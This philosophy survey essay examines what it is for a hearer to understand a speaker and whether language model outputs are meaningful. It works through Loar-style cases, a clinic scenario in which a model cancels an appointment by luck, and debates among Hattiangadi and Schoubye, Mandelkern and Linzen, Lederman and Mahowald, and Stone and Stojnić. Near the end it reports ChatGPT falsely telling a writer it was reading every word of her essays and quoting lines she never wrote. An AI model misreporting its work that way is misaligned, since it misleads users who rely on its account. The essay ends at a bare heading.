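Heck's case depends on the principle that understanding enables the transmission of knowledge. Byrne and Thau (1996), in *In Defence of the Hybrid View*, offered a counterexample, which Heck sets out in a published reply. An amnesiac is staying in Room 101. Alex and Tony independently decide to call him "Winston", and each introduces the name with the words "With 'Winston' I shall denote the amnesiac in Room 101". Alex then says in Tony's hearing "Winston will never recover", and Tony comes to believe what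 she herself would express by that sentence. Her belief isn't knowledge, because she has no reason to connect Alex's "Winston" with her own. But she and Alex use the same name for the same man and introduced it with the same description. According to Byrne and Thau, Tony has understood Alex although no knowledge has passed between them.

Heck (1996), in *Communication and Knowledge*, replies that Tony hasn't understood Alex. If she had called the amnesiac "Wilson" instead, heard Alex say "Winston will never recover", and concluded that Wilson would never recover, we surely wouldn't say that she had understood him. It is hard to see why it should matter that the two names sound the same in the original case. Heck also says the claim was only that people can't understand each other unless they think of the referent in suitably related ways, not that doing so guarantees understanding.

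The reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it makes ways of thinking look less important. Tony thinks of the man under the same description as Alex, so she already has a matching way of thinking. She still lacks any reason to think that Alex is talking about the man she calls "Winston".

Byrne and Thau questioned whether understanding must enable us to acquire knowledge and not merely true beliefs, and Heck concedes that the 1995 paper did little to defend this step in the argument. In the later paper on demonstratives, Heck therefore offers a weaker principle for those who doubt it. If a hearer understands what a speaker says and denies it, their disagreement can't be merely verbal, that is, one they could settle to their joint satisfaction just by explaining what they meant. For example, suppose I say "Bill Bradley was a great athlete" and Alex disagrees. I meant Bradley the basketball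 star and she meant Bradley the politician, and neither of us knows that they are the same man. Because they are, we can't both be right. But once we have explained what we meant, we will both think the matter is settled, so by this principle Alex had not understood me.

The weaker principle also gives the expected verdict on Loar's case. If Jones had said "He can't be a stockbroker, he reads comics all the way into town", Smith could have ended the argument just by pointing at the television. But the weaker principle doesn't obviously help with Winston. If Tony denies that Winston will never recover, and the two of them then explain whom they mean, Tony and Alex will both say "the amnesiac in Room 101" and go on disagreeing about whether he will get better. So someone who relies on the weaker principle alone can say that Jones misunderstood Smith, but needs another reason to say that Tony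 misunderstood Alex.

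## Views between the two: knowledge, recognised intentions and shared words

Winston's case suggests that a matching description isn't enough for understanding, and the hotel guest's case suggests that it isn't necessary. But identifying the right referent isn't enough either, because Jones had the right stockbroker in mind and still misunderstood Smith. Several philosophers have tried to say what Jones was missing without requiring him to think of the stockbroker in the same way Smith did.

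### The clue the speaker meant the hearer to use

Buchanan (2014), who accepts a Millian kind of theory, agrees that Jones misunderstood and uses an idea from Grice to explain why. A speaker normally intends her hearer to notice some feature of what she does and work out her meaning from it. If the hearer works out her meaning from some other feature, communication has failed, even if he grasps exactly what she wanted to tell him.

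Unnsteinsson (2018) retells Buchanan's main example in *Referential Intentions*. Smith and Jones both know that the local cinema is showing a cowboy film called *Flat-top Mountain*. Smith draws a mountain to let Jones know he would like to see the film. Jones thinks the drawing is of a cowboy hat and concludes that Smith would like to see the cowboy film. Jones is right, but only by luck, and we don't need two ways of thinking of the film to explain what went wrong.

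Buchanan explains Loar's case in the same way. Smith assumes that he and Jones both take it for granted that the television in front of them shows a man giving an interview, and Smith intends Jones to rely on this. Jones relies on their conversation about the train instead. Valente's *On Successful Communication, Intentions and False Beliefs* defends Buchanan's criterion. Under this criterion, the hearer must recognise the speaker's communicative intentions and, by doing so, arrive at a thought with the same truth conditions as hers. But Valente argues that the examples are also compatible with Frege's modes of presentation, so Buchanan can resist Loar's conclusion but hasn't refuted it.

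Peet, in *Knowledge-Yielding Communication*, repeats a case he devised against Buchanan. This time Jones sees that Smith wants him to attend to the man on the screen. He notices how much this man looks like the one on the train, assumes that Smith has noticed it too, and concludes that Smith is talking about the man on the train. Jones has started from the feature Smith intended and reached the right man, but he still seems to have misunderstood. Unnsteinsson replies that Buchanan strictly offered only necessary conditions for understanding, and Peet's case shows at most that they aren't sufficient. This defends Buchanan's proposal as stated, but it doesn't explain what else Jones needed.

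### When the speaker takes one man for two

Unnsteinsson thinks that Buchanan and Peet both missed a difference between the film and stockbroker cases. Suppose that, in the film case, Jones takes off his bowler hat and asks Smith, "Can you draw this one, too?" Smith realises that Jones took the mountain for a hat. He might be annoyed, but he might just draw a bowler next to it, since Jones knows which film he wants to see. Unnsteinsson calls such cases *permissive*. In the stockbroker case, if Smith realises that Jones thinks he was talking about the man on the train, he has to correct Jones if he is being cooperative, because as far as Smith knows, that is somebody else. Unnsteinsson calls these cases *restrictive*.

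Loar's case is restrictive because Smith falsely believes that there are two men. If Smith knew there was only one, he could say "He is a stockbroker" while looking at the television and not mind that Jones was thinking of the man from the train.

Unnsteinsson draws a radical conclusion from this. Speakers normally take for granted that they aren't mistaking the thing they refer to for two things. When they do make that mistake, and it bears on the conversation, he suggests that a theorist may decline to assign a unique referent to their words. On this view, there was no right referent for Jones to identify. Unnsteinsson compares the argument from Loar cases to Frege with the argument that we never see objects directly because we sometimes suffer illusions. Many philosophers think that illusions are a special case and don't support such a general conclusion about seeing.

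Onofri objects that Smith surely refers to somebody if he points at the television and Jones looks where he is pointing, even though Smith still believes there are two men. Unnsteinsson could say that this belief is no longer relevant, but nothing important about Smith has changed. Jones's mistake would then be what stopped Smith from referring in the original case, and a speaker addressing a whole room would fail to refer if one listener misunderstood.

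It may also matter whether the speaker takes two things for one or one thing for two. Radulescu (2026) discusses a daughter who took different teddy bears for one and called it "Bill", and accepts for the sake of argument that her "Bill" came to refer to nothing. Radulescu then asks whether someone who takes one thing for two also fails to refer. There seems to be less reason to think so. With several bears we can't say which one "Bill" refers to, but with the stockbroker there is only one candidate. Valente likewise denies that false beliefs of this kind have any fundamental role in an account of communication, and recommends keeping Buchanan's criterion. Unnsteinsson seems right about why Smith would object to Jones's interpretation, but that explanation doesn't require Smith to have failed to refer.

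### Knowing who is meant

Onofri places the fault in the hearer, Jones, whose belief about whom Smith means is true and may be backed by good reasons, but isn't knowledge. Philosophers use the term "Gettier cases" for justified true beliefs that fall short of knowledge, after Edmund Gettier, who made them famous in 1963. According to Onofri, a hearer who accepts a simple statement understands it if and only if she knows that the belief she formed ascribes the same property to the same object as the belief the speaker expressed.

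Onofri holds that the hearer knows this only if she meets a condition called *safe assignment*, which requires that any false belief she has about identity be irrelevant to whether she has assigned the right referent. To apply the condition, we imagine that her false belief is true and ask whether she would still be right about the referent. Jones fails this test. If the man on television really weren't the man on the train, Jones would have picked the wrong man, so he gets the right one only because one mistake cancels out another. The hotel guest passes, because even if he weren't the man on the security screen, the guard would still have sent the text to him, and he would be right to think that "you" meant him.

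Onofri gives another example that fails the test. Rudolf Lingens writes novels under the name Leo Peter. Gustav Lauben, who doesn't know this, asks Lingens to pass a message to Peter. While Lauben writes it, Lingens gets amnesia and forgets both his pen name and his errand. Lauben hands him a note that reads "You are a great writer", and Lingens thanks him for the compliment. Lingens is right that the note is about him, but if he weren't Peter, it would be about somebody else.

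Onofri uses Lingens and the hotel guest to argue that Buchanan's condition is either too strict or too lax. If the guard meant the guest to identify himself from the picture on the screen, the guest failed to do so, though he plainly understood the text. If the guard meant him to use only the fact that the text had an addressee, then Lingens also met the condition when he read the note, though he plainly misunderstood it. Buchanan may have an answer, because the guard presumably meant the guest to use the fact that the text had come to his own phone, and the guest did. Lauben meant the reader to use the fact that the note was for whoever the messenger delivered it to, and Lingens did not use it because he had forgotten that he was a messenger.

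Safe assignment also has a gap. Tony passes the test because she has no false belief to correct about who Winston is, even though she has no reason to connect Alex's use of the name with hers. Onofri can still say that she doesn't *know* whom Alex means, which is surely true, but safe assignment doesn't explain why.

### Agreement that isn't luck

Peet asks a narrower question: what must be right about the communication itself if a hearer is to learn something from what she is told? Suppose Mary tells Petra "Tom is in town", and Petra mishears it as "Tom is a clown". Even if Tom happens to be a clown, Petra doesn't learn this from Mary, because the communication went wrong. If instead Mary lies to her about where Tom is, and Petra hears her correctly, Petra doesn't learn anything either, but the communication was fine. Peet proposes that communication of the kind that can yield knowledge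 meets the following conditions:

1. The speaker tries to communicate a proposition, and the hearer takes her to be communicating one.
2. What the speaker means and what the hearer takes her to mean are either both true or both false.
3. The second condition could not easily have failed.
4. The second condition doesn't hold because of a mere coincidence.

The second condition doesn't require speaker and hearer to have the same proposition in mind. In one of Peet's examples, Branden says that Michael Jordan is tall, meaning over 1.8 metres. Emily takes the cut-off to be a tiny fraction of a millimetre lower. Since Jordan is 1.98 metres tall, she can still learn from Branden that he is tall in her sense. In another example, Sam comes back to his party and asks if there is any beer left. Marie thinks he means the beer the two of them bought, and says no. Sam takes her to mean all the beer, including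 what the guests brought. All of it has gone, and Molly, a guest who knows this, would have corrected Marie if there had been any left. Peet thinks Sam learns that there is no beer, despite misunderstanding Marie, because Molly's presence protected him from error.

The third condition covers similar conversations as well as the actual one. If Pete mixes up France and Poland and hears that Germany invaded France in the Second World War, he will form the true belief that Germany invaded Poland. But if he then hears that the Allies liberated France in 1944, he will form the false belief that they liberated Poland that year.

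Peet added the fourth condition because of his own version of Loar's case. Jones could hardly have got the wrong man, since if he hadn't noticed the likeness, he would have settled on the man on television, who is the same man. His success was therefore stable, but it was still a coincidence. Peet takes his explanation of coincidence from the philosopher Tamar Lando. A boy's ball bounces from one balcony to another, and on each it strikes the high A of a grand piano. The throw caused both notes, and we can explain why the ball struck each one, but nothing further explains why they were the same note. Similarly, we can explain why Smith's thought is about this man and why Jones's is, but nothing further explains why they are about the same man. If Smith instead tells Jones that their friend Charlie has been promoted, a single fact explains why they are both thinking of Charlie: each uses a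 name that goes back through the same chain of speakers. Peet thinks this partly vindicates Frege, since the two thoughts must refer in suitably related ways, but he doesn't make those ways part of what the name means.

The four conditions aren't quite enough. Peet imagines a demon that rewires the hearer's brain to make sure people's beliefs match in truth value. When Bjorn says, some time after Obama left office, that Obama is the current president, the demon makes Berit understand him as saying that the Great Barrier Reef is immune to pollution. Both claims are false, and the match is no accident, but Berit hasn't understood Bjorn. Peet therefore adds that the match must not come about in a deviant way, but leaves open what counts as deviant. Perhaps the match must come from the abilities or the proper functioning of the people involved.

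### Sharing a way of thinking by sharing words

Prosser (2019), in *Shared Modes of Presentation*, holds that two people can share a way of thinking of an object even if they believe very different things about it. He starts with a single person's reasoning. If I think that Hesperus is bright and that Hesperus is a planet, I can conclude that there is a bright planet, without a further premise that both thoughts are about the same thing. Prosser calls this *trading on identity*, a phrase he takes from John Campbell. If my second thought is instead that Phosphorus is a planet, I need the premise that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Prosser holds that two thoughts involve the same way of thinking of a thing exactly when the thinker can trade on identity between them.

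He then applies this to two people. They share a way of thinking when the link between their thoughts is epistemically *transparent*, meaning that the hearer can accept what the speaker tells him without a premise about what the speaker's words refer to. Suppose Jones tells Brown that Smith is tall. Brown might treat Jones's words rather like a foreign language, relying on the hypothesis that by "Smith" Jones means Smith. Prosser calls this *interpretive* communication. It can pass on true beliefs, but Brown could always sensibly wonder whether his hypothesis was right, so he and Jones don't share a way of thinking.

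Prosser believes that most communication isn't like this. Suppose Brown can't tell a beech from an elm, and Jones, who can, tells him that beech trees are tall. Brown can't sensibly wonder whether Jones's word "beech" refers to beeches, because he has no independent idea of what a beech is. He uses the word for whatever the rest of us use it for. Words are public, so when Brown recognises Jones's word as one he uses himself, he is already using it to refer to what everyone else does. He may be wrong about *which* word he has heard. Many people are called Smith, for example, and on Prosser's view each of them has a different name. But if Brown is right about the word, there is no further question of whether he and Jones are talking about the same thing.

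The word "that" is harder because we can use it for anything. Suppose Jones says "That is a wasp" when there are several wasps nearby. Brown picks one out but lets Jones correct him. If Jones then loses sight of the wasp, he can rely on Brown to tell him which one it was. As long as each recognises the other's uses of "that" as belonging with his own, they can both keep track of the same wasp. The words don't have to be the same. If I say "A bear is about to attack me" and you tell me "A bear is about to attack you", we can share a belief about me. We behave differently because only I believe that I am the person about to be attacked.

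Prosser admits that sharing, in this sense, isn't strictly identity. Pronunciation varies, so A might recognise B's "beech" and B might recognise C's, although A and C don't recognise each other's. But this is more of a problem for counting ways of thinking than for deciding whether one hearer understood one speaker.

### "Cancel his appointment"

A man rings a clinic to say that he can't come on Thursday, and the receptionist writes "Cancel his appointment" to the clinic's language model. She wrongly assumes that the model can see who rang. She also knows that a colleague left a patient's record open while checking a bill, but she supposes that it belongs to somebody else. The model takes "his" to mean the patient whose record was last opened. That patient is Mr Okafor, who happens to be the man who rang, so the model cancels the right appointment.

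Onofri's and Peet's conditions concern statements. For a request, we can ask instead whether carrying it out as the model took it would also carry it out as the receptionist meant it, and whether that is a matter of luck. If we assume for now that the model can have beliefs and recognise intentions, the accounts give the following verdicts on Monday:

| Account | Did the model understand her? | Why |
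|---|---|---|
| Referential view | Yes | It picked out the right man. |
| Descriptive view | No | Thinking of him as the patient with the open record doesn't put it in a position to know whom she means. |
| Buchanan | No | She meant it to use the phone call, and it used the open record. |
| Unnsteinsson | No | She takes one man for two, so her "his" has no unique referent. |
| Onofri | No | It doesn't know that it has the right man. |
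| Peet | No | It could easily have had the wrong man. |
| Prosser | Not transparently | It hasn't connected her "his" with the call, so they share no way of thinking of him. At most this is interpretive communication. |

On Tuesday, the colleague leaves Mr Hale's record open, and a Mr Reyes rings. The receptionist writes the same three words, and the model cancels Mr Hale's appointment. On every account, the model has misunderstood her. But on the referential view it understood her on Monday and not on Tuesday, although it interpreted her message in the same way on both days. A defender of the referential view can accept this, since whether a guess is right always depends partly on the world. However, the clinic has as much reason to fix the model on Monday as on Tuesday. Peet's third condition explains why, because Tuesday's mistake could easily have happened on Monday.

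Jones falsely believed that there were two men, but the model has no information about the call and so no beliefs about the caller. It therefore passes the test of safe assignment, as Tony does. Onofri presents safe assignment as an instance of a more general principle, that a person knows something only if her belief isn't false in nearby situations in which she holds it. To work out Onofri's verdict on Monday, we have to apply this general principle to the model, and Tuesday is one of the nearby situations.

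Unnsteinsson and Peet would disagree more if the receptionist had been better informed. Suppose that on Monday she recognised Mr Okafor's voice and could see that the open record was his, but still expected the model to go by the call. She might not mind learning that it had gone by the record, because she would know that it had the right man. On Unnsteinsson's account, the case is now permissive, and she has no reason to insist that the model misunderstood her. On Peet's account, the model still succeeded by luck, assuming that she would have written the same thing no matter whose record was open. This seems to favour Peet, at least for anyone deciding whether to rely on the model, because clearing up the receptionist's confusion about Mr Okafor would not save Mr Hale's appointment.

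### What text can supply

The receptionist was wrong about what the model could see, and she could have avoided the trouble by typing the caller's name. Text can carry the clue a speaker wants the model to use, as long as she puts it in the message or knows the model can find it in the records.

Buchanan's condition requires the hearer to recognise the speaker's intention as well as use the right clue. Harris, in *Intention Recognition as the Mechanism of Human Communication*, describes this recognition as an advanced form of mindreading, in which the hearer infers the intention as the best explanation of what the speaker did. The model would have to represent what the receptionist intends, but it wouldn't obviously need communicative intentions of its own, which sceptics say models lack.

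Harris also doubts that we can settle what communication is by trading counterexamples, as Buchanan, Peet and Unnsteinsson do. Philosophers have been looking for necessary and sufficient conditions since Plato, with approximately zero successes by his count. He would rather study the mechanisms that enable people to communicate. We can begin to study a model's mechanisms by experiment. We can connect the model to the phone log, keep the message the same, and change first the open record and then the latest call, to see which change makes it cancel a different booking. If the latest call determines which booking it cancels, the model is at least using the clue the receptionist intended, though this doesn't yet show that it has recognised her intention.

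Onofri's condition rules out any hearer that can't know things. Peet's third and fourth conditions are easier to apply to a machine, since they concern how reliably the hearer's interpretation matches what the speaker meant, and why it matches. His first two conditions still require a hearer with states that represent the world truly or falsely, but he leaves open whether taking a speaker to mean something requires a belief about her intentions or something more like perception. Even someone who doubts that a model knows anything can use Peet's conditions to explain what was wrong with the penicillin entry in record 4471, which was correct only by coincidence.

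Prosser's condition requires the hearer to be committed to using words as others do and to be open to correction, so a language model may not meet it just by exchanging text, even though a condition about words may look the easiest for it to meet. A model that asks "Whose appointment?" and accepts the receptionist's answer is at least behaving as Brown did about the wasp. Whether or not that amounts to a commitment, sharing a way of thinking in Prosser's sense may not be enough to carry out a request. Brown thinks of beeches in the same way as Jones does, but he couldn't be relied on to pick out the right tree if asked to cut one down. Likewise, a model with no access to the records might share the receptionist's way of thinking of Mr Okafor without knowing which booking was his.

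## The sceptical view: whether a model's words connect with anything

A sceptic denies what we have assumed so far, that the model at the clinic can have thoughts about Mr Okafor. If she is right, the model doesn't think of him at all, so there is no point in asking whether it thinks of him as the receptionist does, or whether it found the right man by luck. On her view, the model took in the marks "Mr Okafor" and put out other marks, and only the people at the clinic connect any of these marks with a man.

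### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compare a language model to a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. As Koch recounts in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, the octopus might learn to imitate perfectly how people use the word "coconut", but Bender and Koller say it wouldn't know what the word means, because it has never been on land and can't connect remarks about coconuts with coconuts. They think a model trained only on text is in the same position. It has plenty of evidence about the *form* of language, meaning which strings of marks go with which, but this doesn't show what the strings are about.

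According to *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024), Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. They use this definition to argue that a model can't learn what words mean, because it can't perceive the things speakers intend to talk about and so can't learn what speakers intend.

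This is an argument about what a model can learn. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) point out in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that whether the model's words refer to anything is a different question. Someone who copies a street sign in an alphabet she can't read has written the name of a street without knowing which street it names, or even that it names a street. Most of the philosophers who have replied to Bender and Koller are interested in whether models can do at least as much as she did.

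### An argument from ambiguity

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models can't do even that. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and other attitudes, such as beliefs about what words mean.
2. Language models don't have these attitudes.
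3. Therefore, what language models produce has no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their defence of the premise about intentions with sentences that can mean two things. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she may mean a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. If she says "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase", she may mean that Frank used a briefcase to hit the boy, or that the boy was holding one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think what she has said depends on what she intended.

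Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat in the window, mistakes it for an animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is, so they naturally take her to be talking about the cricket bat, and on that interpretation she is right. Yet most people would say that what she said was false. If so, her word "bat" meant the animal, although nobody listening had any reason to interpret it that way. People who merely pass on what they have heard are an exception. If Sita had instead overheard someone else say this and reported "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window", her word would mean whatever the first speaker's did, even if she had no idea which meaning that was.

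Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", most readers will take "she" to be Maya. But if we add that Sita can't recognise anyone at a distance without her red glasses, readers can easily take "she" to be Sita. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore conclude that if a model with no intentions produced these two sentences, there would be no fact about which woman "she" referred to.

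They then extend the argument to words that aren't ambiguous in English. Any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker with the conventions of one of them. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English, and the speaker's intention partly determines which she is speaking. The intention can be unconscious. Roughly, it is enough that a thought about a car leads her to say "boot".

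### Do models lack the needed attitudes?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye base the premise that models lack these attitudes on how models work. They point out that the tokens a model processes as numbers are often only fragments of words. Engineers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, so nothing in the network indicates that its numbers stand for words. They also say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector (list of numbers) whether the word refers to the animal or the sports equipment. The model therefore has nothing that could play the part of Sita's thought about an animal.

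Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare how a person and a language model answer the same question. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights, a neighbourhood in Queens, to New York University, she understands the question, remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and that the university is near there, and says so because she wants to answer truthfully. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the model just predicts one token after another. It has no memories about Jackson Heights to consult, only stored information about sequences of tokens.

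The claim about vectors is at best incomplete. "Bat" may start with the same vector in every sentence, but attention then adjusts that vector to fit the context. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, give the example of "racket", which gets one kind of vector near words such as "tennis" and "serve" and another kind near "din" and "banging". They cite strong evidence that models generally distinguish word senses in this way.

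A sceptic can reply that a difference between two lists of numbers doesn't make one of them about animals. That is true, but it isn't obvious what makes a pattern of activity in Sita's brain about animals either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe Sita's beliefs and memories but the model's calculations, which accounts for much of the contrast between the two. To show that the model has no thoughts about Jackson Heights, they need to say what makes some of Sita's states thoughts about it and show that nothing in the model meets the same condition. Part of their answer is that her concepts correspond to words and lead her to use them, but the evidence about "racket" suggests that something in a model may do this too.

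### Text with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen reply to the worry about form by comparing two patterns that look alike. At a picnic, some ants leave a trail in the sand that happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved this.

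On Kripke's account, someone who has read only one sentence about Peano, and a false one, can still refer to him because they belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model's training text also comes from that community. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's inputs are "forms with particular histories of referential use" rather than mere forms, and that those histories connect the words to things whether or not the model has any access to them.

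They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They think it depends on whether a model belongs to a linguistic community in the relevant sense, and they consider several reasons for saying that it doesn't. For example, perhaps Luke belongs because he can draw ordinary inferences, such as that Peano was a person, but models are good at learning these connections between words.

Intentions are a more serious problem. Luke needn't intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, since his only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. But perhaps he must at least intend to use the name as his community does, in the unreflective way a child would. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even this kind of intention. They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for sending and receiving text. If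 he learned to write "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", we would probably say that he was talking about Peano. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that isolation rules out reference, but it doesn't show that a model can have intentions, because Izzy is human and presumably has them.

Koch tries to do without intentions altogether. He assumes that models have no mental states and asks why Kripke required a speaker who learns a name to intend to use it as others do. Koch thinks the requirement was meant to ensure that the speaker continues the existing use of the name, and to exclude people who give it to something else, such as an aardvark. Once she has learned the name, she normally uses it without thinking, and it keeps its referent unless she intends to use it differently. So something must link her use to other people's when she first learns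 the name, but it needn't be an intention. Koch says that training provides this link for a model, because engineers build the model to use words just as the texts do.

This account plausibly explains how a model's "Obama" could refer to Obama, but Mr Okafor is probably not mentioned in the training text. Koch allows that a chatbot could in principle pick up a name from a user's message and inherit its referent, though usually only within that conversation, because most models don't add users' messages to their training data. So if the clinic's model writes "I have cancelled Mr Okafor's appointment", it may be referring to the man the receptionist meant. Training would explain why the model keeps using names as its users do, but the link to this man would come from the receptionist's message.

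### How Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. They object that borrowing a name takes an intention to borrow it, as Kripke said, and that a general intention to speak like everyone else isn't enough. English speakers use "bat" for both animals and sports equipment, so intending to speak like them doesn't settle which of the two a particular use of "bat" refers to.

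They make a similar point about names in reply to Cappelen and Dever, who propose that a system can refer to whatever is the main causal source of the information it received in training. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what the training text contains under that name, the proposal implies that a model refers to the boxer when it tells another Muhammad his credit score.

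This seems a good objection to any view that training alone determines what a name refers to. It is weaker if the referent can come from the conversation, as Koch allows. The objection about borrowing is harder to settle. Training can replace the intention if it is needed only for continuity. But if the intention also has to select one of several meanings, something else in the model must do that, and the adjusted vectors are the obvious candidate.

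Other philosophers reply to the sceptic without appealing to history. Piantadosi and Hill apply to models the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words and concepts. On this view, anyone who infers "A and B" from "A" and "B", and infers each of them from "A and B", means *and* by "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can have the same structure without meaning anything. Anders Søgaard argued in 2022 that models represent the meanings of all kinds of expressions, because their vectors have nearly the same arrangement across languages and also match the structure of perceptual and physical spaces. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the same objection to him, but it seems weaker here, since far fewer things could match the arrangement of a whole vocabulary than could match a single circuit.

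Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that models' outputs are useful, even if they mean nothing, because we give them an *ersatz* meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. When someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the model produces "Yes, a bat is a mammal", we interpret "bat" as the animal because that makes the answer relevant and informative. We could interpret the ants' trail in the same way.

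### Libraries, photocopiers and Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald use the name *bibliotechnism* for the view that language models are tools for passing on what people have written, like libraries and printing presses, rather than agents. The view develops an idea of the psychologist Alison Gopnik. It holds that a language model's words have only *derivative* meaning, which depends on a causal connection to words written by someone with beliefs, desires and intentions. Their model for this is a photocopier, which has no intentions, though a photocopied biography of Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare. Nobody has to supervise the connection. If a page falls out of the biography and blows into a broken photocopier, the copies will still be about Shakespeare.

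But models often write sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how these could have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler programs. One copies single words at random from human texts. Each word still refers, but a string of them isn't a meaningful sentence, even if it happens to look like one. Another replaces every name in a human sentence with a different name. If it turns "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, because the program keeps the grammatical structure of the original. A language model doesn't keep the structure of any one sentence, but Lederman and Mahowald suggest that it preserves a more general property, intelligibility. Current models overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and they would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

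Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that models respond to intelligibility itself. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but quite different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and produce the same outputs. But a photocopier would also make the same copies of a page no matter what the words on it meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning, so the example doesn't show that a model's outputs have none. They can still say that a model changes its sources much more than a photocopier does.

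Lederman and Mahowald argue that models' ability to invent names poses a different problem for bibliotechnism. They asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure and tell them true facts about the person under a made-up name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. If, as is likely, no one had ever called him that, the name can't have inherited its referent from the training text. A model that drew a new picture out of keyboard characters and named its parts would be an even clearer case, because those parts wouldn't have existed before. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be able to do this, but said that more work was needed to establish how reliably.

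A defender of bibliotechnism could look for human intentions elsewhere. They might come from the people who rated the model's answers in training, but a model without that training could probably do the task too. They might come from the user, who intends the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But Lederman and Mahowald think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if a random process happened to generate the same prompt. They find it more promising to appeal to the reader's intentions, though this makes it hard to explain why equally readable marks made by wind in sand don't mean anything.

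It would be simpler to say that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts less than gravity does and is no simpler. But saying that someone bought a coffee because she wanted one is far simpler than explaining the purchase in terms of her cells. Supposing that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre likewise helps to predict how it would answer further questions about her. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, though they don't claim that the theory is true. They add that spiders may have these too,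 so having them wouldn't make models especially intelligent.

### Meaning without a mind

Stone and Stojnić trace the whole dispute to three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. What they write is meaningful only if they have communicative intentions.
3. They don't have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that chatbots write anything meaningful. Cappelen and Dever, in a later book that Stone and Stojnić quote, accept that ChatGPT has communicative intentions. Their Whole Hog Thesis holds that it is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans, able to make assertions, ask questions, and have beliefs and desires. They think the impressions people get from talking to ChatGPT are reliable enough to justify revising philosophical theories of mind and language to fit them. Stone and Stojnić object that we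 know something about how ChatGPT works, and that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a communicative intention would be if ChatGPT had one.

Stone and Stojnić themselves deny that meaning requires communicative intentions, even in people. Suppose a contestant in a trivia quiz intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but by a slip of the tongue says "rats". Her answer is false and she loses the point, because her word meant *rats* even though she didn't intend to use it. Or suppose a doctor means to text his child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends the message to a nurse. If the nurse gives a patient a test at four, she can fairly say she was following the doctor's instructions, and it would be bizarre to tell her that the message only seemed to mean something.

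Stone and Stojnić think that what a speaker says depends on which word their mental vocabulary supplied and where that word came from. The quiz contestant's vocabulary supplied "rats". Their account also gives a different explanation of why Sita was wrong about the window. She took the thing for an animal, so her vocabulary presumably supplied the word for the animal. Her intention and her vocabulary agree, so her case can't show which of them determines what she said. Slips of the tongue are better evidence because intention and vocabulary differ, and this evidence seems to favour Stone and Stojnić. In their view, a trained model also selects words, and causal chains link its words through the training text to other people's. The model doesn't have to understand the conventions of English for its words to count as English, just as a chess program doesn't have to understand the rules of chess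 for its moves to count as moves.

Pronouns are harder for Stone and Stojnić, who argue that linguistic rules settle what a pronoun refers to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz poked him because of the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence just compares what Phil and Liz did. But something still has to settle which of these relations the sentence expresses. A human speaker's intention might do this, but for a model, Stone and Stojnić need something in the way it produced the sentence to do it instead.

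Stone and Stojnić also answer the example of Marion Starlight. Suppose a friend gives you the same description but is thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras, and has mixed up the facts. Stone and Stojnić say the text is still about Robespierre. If they are right, a new name can refer to someone without an intention to refer to him. This is consistent with the fact that people who wrongly credit Gödel with Schmidt's proof are still talking about Gödel, because "Gödel" already had a referent, while only the description can settle who "Marion Starlight" refers to. Even if they are right, the interpretationist can keep her argument, because it depends on how well an intention explains the model's behaviour, not on whether the name needs one.

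Stone and Stojnić do not mean it as praise when they say that a chatbot's text is meaningful. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. We can call these claims false only if they meant something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the claims were false on the interpretation we pretend is correct, which would be enough for Guinzburg's purposes.

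### Writing a reply and reading a request

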